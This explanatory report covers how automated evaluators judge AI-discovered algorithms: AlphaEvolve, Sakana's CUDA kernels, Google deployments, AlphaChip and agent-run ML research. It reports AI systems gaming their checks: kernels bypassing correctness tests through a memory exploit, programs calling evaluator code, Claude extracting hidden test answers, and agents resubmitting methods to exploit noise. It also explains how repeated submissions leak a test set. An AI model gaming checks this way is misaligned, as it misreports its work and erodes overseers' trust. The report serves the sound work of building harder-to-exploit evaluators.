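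Partial credit can also reward polygons that are not close to a solution. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equally far from it. To look for a counterexample, Georgiev and colleagues defined an error that measured how unequal the distances from each vertex to four others were. But four vertices crowded together are all at nearly the same distance from a vertex far away, so crowding would reduce the error without making the polygon any closer to a counterexample. They therefore divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which raises the error when vertices are crowded. AlphaEvolve found polygons where every vertex is equally far from three others, but none with four.

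Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of a similar problem when the score is a weighted sum. AlphaEvolve may raise the part that is easiest to improve and ignore the rest. The guide recommends two or three trial runs to adjust the weights.

### Sakana AI's GPU kernels

Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, published a much larger set of false results in February 2025. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) described a system that writes and evolves *CUDA kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. They tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, each defined by a reference program written with the PyTorch library. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with the reference program's and timed both.

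On 186 tasks, they reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's standard version, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For some operations the reported speedup was 50 times or more, and the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times.

Outsiders couldn't reproduce the large speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), someone on Twitter examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana AI's statement that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the check, and had also found other flaws in the tasks. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluator and promised a revised paper. Before publication, it had discarded some results because the kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

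Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that already holds the correct answer. The kernel also takes almost no time to run, so a search for speed will rank it above every real solution.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had exploited these flaws to get false speedups of 50 to 120 times. A single false speedup of 100 times among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5.

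Some of the flaws were in the tasks themselves. For example, if every correct output is smaller than the error the evaluator allows, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The revised paper introduces a benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting values.

### Making evaluators harder to exploit

The weakest common repair is to isolate the evaluator so that candidate programs can't read or change it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) shows the need for this in a cloud scheduling task, where some programs found the evaluator's functions in memory, used them to score several plans, and returned the best. This would be legitimate in AlphaEvolve's search mode, where people want only the object that the program finds, but here the researchers wanted a rule that could schedule jobs without an evaluator. They discarded every score above 0.015, because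 genuine programs reached only about 0.01. A cutoff like this would also discard a real breakthrough, and would miss a hack with a modest score.

Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, and rejecting programs that use commands for inspecting their surroundings. *Progress over Points* (2025) goes further on a task that scores programs by how quickly they train a language model to a given accuracy. Its evaluator sets the training data, the test data and the formula for the error just before each run, overriding any changes the program has made. The best program took 172.7 seconds, and the previous record was 175.2. But isolation doesn't fix a bad test. The function f from the start of this section passes the grid check without any access to the evaluator.

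Random inputs make it harder to fit a program to known test points. The function f dips below zero on 6% of the range from 0 to 1, so 100 random points would all miss the dip about 0.2% of the time. But if a search proposed 1,000 functions with dips of that width, about two would pass, and the search would keep them. Functions with narrower dips would pass more often. Random inputs also make scores vary between runs. Google Cloud therefore recommends using the same random inputs throughout the search, then testing the top-scoring programs on new data.

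Some errors appear only on inputs that a random test is unlikely to include. The usual test of a GPU kernel runs it on a few random inputs of one fixed size. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that had passed another system's tests, and found that 39.5% were wrong regardless of the error tolerance chosen. Such kernels may fail when the input changes size, give different answers when rerun on the same input, or return a finite number where the right answer is infinite. Many of these may be plain bugs, but a search for speed will keep a bug that makes a kernel faster if the tests don't detect it.

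A second checker can catch errors in the first if it uses a different method. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues needed the total area covered by overlapping triangles. They calculated it with a geometry library and checked the result by sampling many points and counting how many were covered. A bug in the library would probably not affect the count. But if they had chosen the wrong area to measure, the check would have missed the mistake because both methods would have measured that same area.

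The second checker can also be a language model that reads the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect every candidate that passes, and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. Otherwise, most later programs could descend from one hack with an inflated score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks, and that adding held-out tests helped only a little. Finding subtle errors is harder. Lange, Sun and colleagues trained three language-model checkers to spot faulty kernels, and these were right 73% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

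Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether the point (0.1, 0.3) lies on the line y = x + 0.2. It does, but standard computer arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a strict check rejects the point. A tolerance would fix this case but would also accept points that narrowly miss the line. Exact arithmetic uses fractions instead, and 1/10 + 1/5 is exactly 3/10. Georgiev and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This restriction excludes arrangements that can't exist on a whole-number grid, so the search might miss the best one. Exact arithmetic also can't check infinitely many points one by one, so by itself it wouldn't have caught f.

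A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a program such as Lean can check every step. But a proof can be hard to find. In the work on Kakeya sets, AlphaProof produced a Lean proof only for the three-dimensional construction. A proof of correctness also doesn't show that a program is fast on a particular chip. And people have to state the right theorem. For example, Lean would accept a proof that (x − 0.22)(x − 0.28) is not negative at any multiple of 0.1. That theorem is true, but the function is negative at 0.25.

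## What does use in production prove about an algorithm found by AI?

Google and the developers of a widely used C++ library now run code that AI systems found with automated evaluators. Engineers usually check more than a score before they adopt an algorithm, so adoption is evidence of quality. It bears differently on four questions:

- Is the algorithm correct?
- Is it faster or cheaper on the adopter's own workload?
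- Is it worth maintaining?
- Is it new?

Use in production is almost no evidence that an algorithm is new. A company can save a significant amount of money by replacing a carelessly written routine with a textbook method from the 1960s.

### Four changes at Google

Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's own systems.

| Change | Score during the search | Safeguard | Reported result |
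|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for scheduling jobs in data centres | Simulation of past workloads | Ranks only machines that can run the job; test on unseen workloads | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources, measured after rollout |
| Kernel for training Gemini | Running time on TPUs | Changes only how the kernel divides its work; test on unseen input sizes | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% lower |
| Attention kernel | Running time on GPUs | Random tests, then a check by experts | Kernel 32% faster |
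| TPU circuit | Chip area and power | Verification, then a check by designers | Part of an upcoming TPU |

The scheduling rule has the best evidence. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, that processor capacity is *stranded*. AlphaEvolve's rule works out the share c of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and the share m of its free memory. The machine's priority is then

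−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c = m and to more otherwise, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |
| B | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

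Machine A ranks last because the job would leave it with half a core and 36 GB of memory, which few other jobs could use. Machine C ranks above B, so among balanced machines the rule ranks the emptier one higher, which is the opposite of best fit.

A bad rule of this kind could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it, because Borg excludes those machines beforehand. After the test on unseen workloads, Google rolled the rule out to all its data centres, and measurements there agreed with the simulator. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. Google chose it over a rule from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could read and debug it, which makes it easier to maintain.

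The white paper gives no margin of error for the 0.7% and doesn't explain how the team isolated the rule's effect. In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the mix of jobs could look like a gain from the rule. Running the old rule on a random half of the machines at the same time would avoid this, but outsiders can't tell whether Google did so. The rule may also do worse on other companies' workloads, as FunSearch's bin-packing rules did on unfamiliar item sizes.

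### How much of the training time did the kernel take?

The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the block sizes. These sizes affect how long the chip waits for data but not the result of the multiplication. The team collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, used half of the sizes in the search and kept the other half for testing.

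The two reported gains show roughly what share, p, of the training time the kernel took. If "23% faster" means the kernel takes 23% less time, then 0.23p = 0.01 and p is about 4.3%. If it means the kernel does 23% more work per second, its time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and p is about 5.3%. So the kernel took roughly 4 to 5% of the training time, and even a kernel that took no time couldn't have saved more than that. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded.

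The search also saved engineers' time, though Google's accounts differ on how much. The white paper says days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, while the announcement says they replaced weeks of work.

### Correct changes with an unclear benefit

Attention is the central computation in most language models. AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster, for one configuration of one model, by editing low-level code that a compiler had already optimised. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Random tests guided the search, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This extra check matters because faulty kernels can pass random tests, as Shrestha found. Novikov and colleagues report no measurement of the kernel in production, so the 32% is a benchmark result.

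The TPU change removed unnecessary bits from a circuit used in matrix multiplication. For example, the sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 30, which fits in 5 bits, so a sixth bit would always be 0. Google's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But the synthesis tools that turn a circuit description into logic gates found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip may be no smaller or more efficient than it would have been without AlphaEvolve. The change's inclusion in a TPU is good evidence that it was correct, but not that it improved the chip.

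### Google's reports from 2026

In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reduced *write amplification* in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Spanner rewrites some data when it merges new data with old, so storing 1 GB might lead to 10 GB of writes. A 20% reduction would bring this down to 8 GB. They also report that AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers made software take up nearly 9% less storage. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says in the update that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The update doesn't describe the evaluators or measurements behind these claims, and it gives no figure for the circuit.

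The results from Google's customers are also company statements. Klarna reports training a model twice as fast, the chemistry software company Schrödinger reports a fourfold speedup of its models of forces between atoms, and the advertising company WPP reports a 10% gain in accuracy. FM Logistic reports 10.4% more efficient routes, which save over 15,000 km a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totaled about 144,000 km a year, or 400 km a day, which would be a fairly small operation.

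According to the update, AlphaEvolve also found better *cache replacement policies* in two days, where people had needed months. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the policy decides what to drop when it is full. The claim appears to come from *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built on AlphaEvolve and uses nearly the same words. The evaluator was ChampSim, a simulator that estimates how many instructions a processor completes per clock cycle. The researchers tested the policies on recordings of Google workloads. Compared with dropping the data that had gone unused for longest, the new policy was 8.2% faster and the best earlier policy was 2.9% faster.

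These are simulated gains, and Gupta and colleagues report no deployment. The final test used longer stretches of the same 11 workloads as the search, so it doesn't show how the policy performs on other workloads. That matters because rankings changed completely between workloads. Mockingjay, the earlier record holder on a standard set of benchmarks, was 9.5% slower than the simple rule on Google's workloads.

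The ChampSim simulator also had a loophole. In an early experiment, a policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4% because it let some writes skip the cache. ChampSim doesn't support this, so the skipped writes vanished, whereas a real processor would have had to send them to main memory. ChampSim's code included a check for such writes, but the compiler removed it when the researchers turned on optimisation to speed up the simulator. Gupta and colleagues also had to check by hand that the final policies could be built in hardware.

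### AlphaDev's routines in a public library

AlphaDev's sorting routines went through public review. On 24 January 2022, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared, Gelmi (2022) proposed adding them to LLVM's C++ library in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Gelmi said that reinforcement learning had produced the routines and reported that they sorted random whole numbers faster on Intel, ARM and AMD processors.

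One reviewer noticed that the benchmark results for sorting four items were "generally pretty bad". O'Dwyer (2022) replied that slower sorting of such short lists was a good trade for faster sorting of long ones, but had only glanced at the code. Mankowitz and colleagues later reported large gains for four items, so the code may have changed after the review. The poor results may also have come from lists already in order, where a processor can predict branches easily and gains little from removing them.

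A commenter on LLVM's review page wrote that the library's existing sorting tests "might be lacking quite a bit" and asked for tests on data other than numbers and on lists scattered across memory. The new routines don't handle such data, but a mistake in the patch could have broken the code that does.

LLVM accepted the routines on 8 April 2022, and they were still in the library in May 2026. LLVM uses them only for numbers stored next to each other in memory and sorted in ordinary ascending or descending order. A program that sorts names, or sorts numbers by a custom rule, uses the older code with branches.

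Four years in a widely used library are good evidence that the routines are correct, and AlphaDev's exact check had already covered every possible ordering of the inputs. Those years also show that the maintainers find the routines worth keeping, but they are weaker evidence of speed, because maintainers have little reason to replace code that works. Better evidence about speed came from outsiders, who could time the published code themselves. Neri, and Ullrich and Hack, did so and showed that faster routines exist.

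### The AlphaChip dispute

AlphaChip is a Google system that uses reinforcement learning to place *macros*, large components such as blocks of memory, on a chip. It puts them on a grid one at a time, and another program then arranges the smaller components around them. The reward is a proxy score that combines wiring length, component density and wiring congestion. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those by human experts.

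Google points to AlphaChip's use in real chips. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, these include several TPUs, the Axion processors and other chips that Google hasn't announced. Critics reply that nobody outside Google has reproduced the results, and that older methods do better in public tests. One such method is *simulated annealing*, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts bad ones less often over time. A 2022 study by Google researchers found that annealing beat AlphaChip.

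In 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" (quoted in AIwire, 2023). An author addendum followed in 2024 to clarify the paper's methods.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, defended the work and objected to how critics had tested it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised in late 2025, repeated their own earlier tests with these objections in mind:

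| Objection to the earlier tests | Change in the new tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chips | Used Google's pre-trained model, and also pre-trained their own |
| Too little computing | Ran 256 processes to collect training data instead of 26 |
| Training may have stopped too early | Trained for 400 rounds instead of the suggested 200 |
| Outdated chip technology | Added designs in 7-nanometre technology |
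| No peer review | Published in a peer-reviewed journal |

Annealing still got a better proxy score than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases, and its layouts needed less wiring in seven. AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in more than half the cases. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computing. On one design it took about 21,500 processor-hours, counting a GPU as ten processors, while annealing took about 900.

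The new tests weakened some criticisms of AlphaChip. AlphaChip starts from rough component positions calculated by a commercial tool, so the tool might be responsible for part of AlphaChip's results. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that these positions reduced the wiring by up to 10%, but the positions made little difference with the newer version of AlphaChip.

Goldie and Mirhoseini had also objected that the critics compared AlphaChip with newer commercial software, according to Communications of the ACM. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried three versions of that software on one design, the oldest released in 2019. All three produced layouts with less wiring than AlphaChip's but worse timing.

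The proxy score is itself a problem because it only weakly predicts the quality of the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good proxy scores and completed each with a commercial design tool, whose results the *Nature* paper had called the ground truth. They then measured how well the ranking by proxy score matched the ranking by each final measure, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.40 for wiring and 0.32 for power, but below 0.1 for area and timing. Correlations tend to be lower among layouts that are all fairly good, but a search has to choose among such layouts in its final stages.

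### Can both sides be right?

The two sides even disagree about whether anyone has reproduced AlphaChip's results. *That Chip Has Sailed* quotes a committee's finding that someone had independently reproduced them on the original data. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction published in a journal or at a conference. Both statements can be true, because Google hasn't released most of the original data and a reproduction on that data may not have been published.

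Likewise, AlphaChip could be useful on Google's blocks and still do worse than annealing on public designs. According to Google's addendum, engineers have used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. When Cheng and colleagues tested a design with 532 macros, annealing needed 12% less wiring than AlphaChip and took about 10 hours instead of 189. But they made this design by copying a small processor four times, so it may not resemble a block of a TPU.

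Use in production shows that AlphaChip's layouts can meet the requirements of a working chip. To show that AlphaChip is better than annealing or commercial software, Google would have to publish a comparison on the same blocks. It could also run the public benchmarks itself, as the critic Madden suggests in Communications of the ACM. Both sides have interests at stake. Google is defending its own system, and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

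Researchers have meanwhile looked for better ways to score chip placements. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics. It proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead of writing a formula for it.

### What adoption adds to a benchmark

A production system receives inputs that a benchmark's designers didn't think of, and someone has to fix it when it fails. One policy won in the ChampSim simulator by dropping writes, which would corrupt data on a real processor. Engineers deciding whether to adopt an algorithm also consider things that few evaluators measure, such as the time it takes to understand and maintain the code.

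When only the adopter sees the data, outsiders don't know which alternatives it tried or how many other changes failed. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect, and its measurements have a typical random error of 0.3 percentage points. On average, about one change will appear to save 0.7% or more, and a company that announces only successes will announce it. Such a chance result is a less likely explanation for the reported benefit of Google's scheduling rule, because the results from the simulator, the unseen workloads and the later measurements all agreed. For the Spanner and customer figures, readers have only the companies' word.

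## Can a validation metric judge machine-learning research done by AI?

Machine-learning research has a built-in evaluator. Researchers train a model, test it on data it hasn't seen and get a score, often within minutes. An AI agent can therefore test hundreds of ideas without anyone reading them. Each score is a valid measurement for the model, data and hardware that produced it, but a company training a much larger model needs to know whether the gain will carry over.

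### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the *training data* by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Researchers then compare versions of the model on the *validation data*, which were not used to adjust the weights, and pick the best. They set the *test data* aside until the end, then use them to measure the version they picked. They need this third part because picking a version by its validation score is also a way of fitting the validation data. If 50 versions are equally good, one will happen to suit the validation data best, and its score will overstate how good that version is.

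For language models, the usual score is the *validation loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives a probability of 1/8 to the piece that actually comes next, the loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte if that piece is four bytes long. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different lengths.

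Validation loss is an easy score for a search to use. The experiments run entirely on a computer, and a slightly better idea tends to get a slightly lower loss, so the score shows which ideas came close. A model also can't lower its loss on unseen text by memorising its training data.

### Karpathy's overnight loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simple version of such a search in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes it, the project has three main files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. Another contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions that a person writes in plain English. Each round then works as follows:

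1. The agent edits the training file.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It compares the bits per byte on validation data with the best result so far.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise.

Every run gets the same amount of time, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. A large, slow model and a small, fast one can therefore be compared on equal terms, but which does better depends on the hardware, since a faster chip might favour the larger model.

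Karpathy ran a private version of the loop for two days on a 12-layer language model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists some of them, including a fix for a missing multiplier that had made the model spread its attention too thinly, and better values for several settings of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

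Karpathy then tried the changes on a 24-layer model. His *nanochat* project tracks how quickly people can train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. The project's *Leaderboard* shows that the agent's changes cut the time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Most of the reduction came from training on about 8% less text, and the time per piece of text fell by only about 3%.

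The CORE score is noisy. When Karpathy trained the previous record's recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. The seven runs averaged 0.2571, just above GPT-2, while five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690. If scores vary equally under both recipes, this rise is nearly four times the typical random error in such a comparison. The agent's 20 changes together therefore improved the score at 24 layers, but these runs don't show that each change helped.

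Other settings have transferred less well. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model needed a batch twice as large. For this reason, the nanochat project accepts only changes that work at every depth. It may also reject a faster recipe if the code is too messy, which the loss does not measure.

A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. In a discussion on Hacker News, Karpathy said he had told the agent to look for ideas in a similar project, and that it had added new components to the model as well as tuning settings. One commenter argued that standard tuning methods would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Another worried that five-minute runs favor recipes that improve quickly at first. If recipe A reached 0.95 bits per byte in five minutes but never got below 0.90, while recipe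 B was at 0.97 after five minutes but eventually reached 0.80, the loop would keep A. The 1.80-hour record is some evidence that the first round's changes weren't of this kind, because they still helped in a much longer run.

### The best of 1,000 useless changes

Two training runs with the same recipe usually end with different losses, because training starts from random weights. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes that do nothing, and chance shifts each score up or down by a typical amount (standard deviation) of 0.001. The average shift is zero, but the best of the 1,000 will look about 0.003 better. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected gains are:

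| Useless changes tried | Apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0039 |

A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also collect useless changes along the way. If all scores are equally good apart from luck, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. After a starting score and 700 useless changes, the loop will have kept

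1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

of them. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, which is more than luck would explain, but a few of the 20 may do nothing.

Repeating the run with new random seeds exposes most lucky results. The average of eight runs has a typical error of 0.001/√8 ≈ 0.00035, so a useless change that first looked 0.0032 better will probably end up within 0.0004 of zero. Repeating only the ten most promising changes eight times takes 80 runs, while repeating all 1,000 seven more times would take 7,000.

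Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't remove luck that comes from the validation data, because every run uses the same documents and a change may happen to suit them. A fresh test set reveals this. But it can't replace new seeds, because a lucky run may produce a model that really is better at predicting all kinds of text, even though the change to its recipe did nothing.

A test set also stops being fresh once the search has access to its scores. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a server returns only the number of correct answers. An agent can change one answer at a time and resubmit, and whether the score rises or falls shows which answer is right. After about 1,000 submissions, the agent knows every answer. Anthropic reports that its model Claude has extracted test answers from a remote scoring service.

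*Adaptive overfitting* means fitting a test by repeatedly using its scores. It can happen gradually, without any such trick, when a search keeps whatever scores well. This happened in some of the programming-contest runs in EvoTrace, where public scores rose while private scores fell.

Published comparisons can have the same weakness. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on nine tasks, six of them from the competition site Kaggle. They picked the algorithm with the highest evaluation score for each task and reported gains of 0.39% to 666%. Luck could explain part of the smallest gain, a rise in score from 0.7187 to 0.7214 for predicting how mRNA vaccines break down, but it can't explain the largest, which came from replacing a circle-packing program that often produced invalid packings.

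### Agents in a training race

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a person together. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but recent human entries looked much the same. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The contest's history includes only successes, so nobody can tell how many attempts the agents needed or how much people guided them.

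The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The agents' best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human one. The agents relied heavily on ideas from people's public entries. When the instructions required new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

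A larger experiment in August cut off internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 agent runs with 18 models. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, which people had by then reduced to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and the next best model closed 54%. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

To claim a record in this experiment, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe would pass by luck alone about one time in 1,000. This implies a typical random variation of about 0.0013 per run, close to the figure in the example above. The rule is more reliable for a single claim than for a long search, because if an agent submitted 1,000 useless variants of a recipe that averages 3.28, about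 one would still be expected to pass. According to Mintlify, OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest also requires a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005, with enough runs to show that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The agents found similar ideas, but the better agents were more careful with noise. Prime Intellect had deliberately left some facts about the noise out of the instructions and had slightly overestimated its size. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad seed, while stronger ones repeated borderline tests with three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising. Some also compared two recipes on the same seed, which removes most of the random difference between them.

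The ranking of the models is noisy too. Prime Intellect started at least three copies of most agents and continued the best one after about 24 hours. At that point, two copies of the same agent typically differed by 54 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 finished only 24 steps ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so their order could easily have been reversed.

### Alignment research against a single score

Anthropic has tested agents on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels, and a method trains it to 75% using the weak model's labels,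 the score is 15/20 = 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that nine Claude agents scored 0.97 on a task about which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents took five days and cost about $18,000. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods scored 0.23. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. If those scores came from the same test data as the reported result, that data served as validation data.

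The methods did less well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on two new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for judging mathematical answers and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it produced a gain of 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

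A second study used different data for different purposes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so that a method couldn't score well without improving on every benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0.

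The researchers used a further benchmark, hidden from the agents, to choose among the leading methods. The final test was Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The agents' top methods beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The chosen methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they improved nearly all the Petri results. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

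On the benchmarks the agents could see, their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues point out that these figures are biased upwards, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting the same method for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

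The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The main study had used Petri as an independent test, but in this experiment Petri served as validation data and the agent optimised the score directly, so the 65% probably overstates how close the agent came.

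### Research that people grade

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers a wider mix of research work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. Engineers can test and time serving code automatically, so an automatic score doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed.

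In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. The best agents in the speedrun did return to ideas they had rejected, but they could use the loss to check whether a second attempt was better. A written analysis has no such signal, and a model judge may not provide one either, because Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

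### What a lower loss leaves open

If a lower loss holds up with new seeds and fresh text, it shows that one recipe trains a model to predict that kind of text better than another does, for a given model size and training budget. It doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible. In the May speedrun, Prime Intellect had Claude remove components from its best recipe one at a time and retune some settings. This saved about 20 more steps, because some of the components were making the recipe worse. A component can help when an agent adds it and become useless after later changes, and a loop that only adds improvements will leave it in.

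A lower loss on a small model may also fail to predict results on larger ones. METR cites research showing that the biggest gains in training efficiency have come from ideas that help more as models grow. Short runs on a small model can undervalue such ideas and favour tricks that work only at that size. Some speedrun ideas do carry over, including Muon, an optimiser introduced early in the contest that has since helped train large models such as Kimi K2. But Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest will scale.

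The loss doesn't include the cost of the search. The May experiment used about 14,000 GPU-hours to save 60 of 2,990 steps, or 2%. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price nanochat quotes for a similar chip, that comes to $42,000. The search would pay for itself only if the recipe also saved 2% on at least $2.1 million of training, far beyond the scale of the contest. Saving steps may not save time either, because the gain disappears if each step takes 2% longer.

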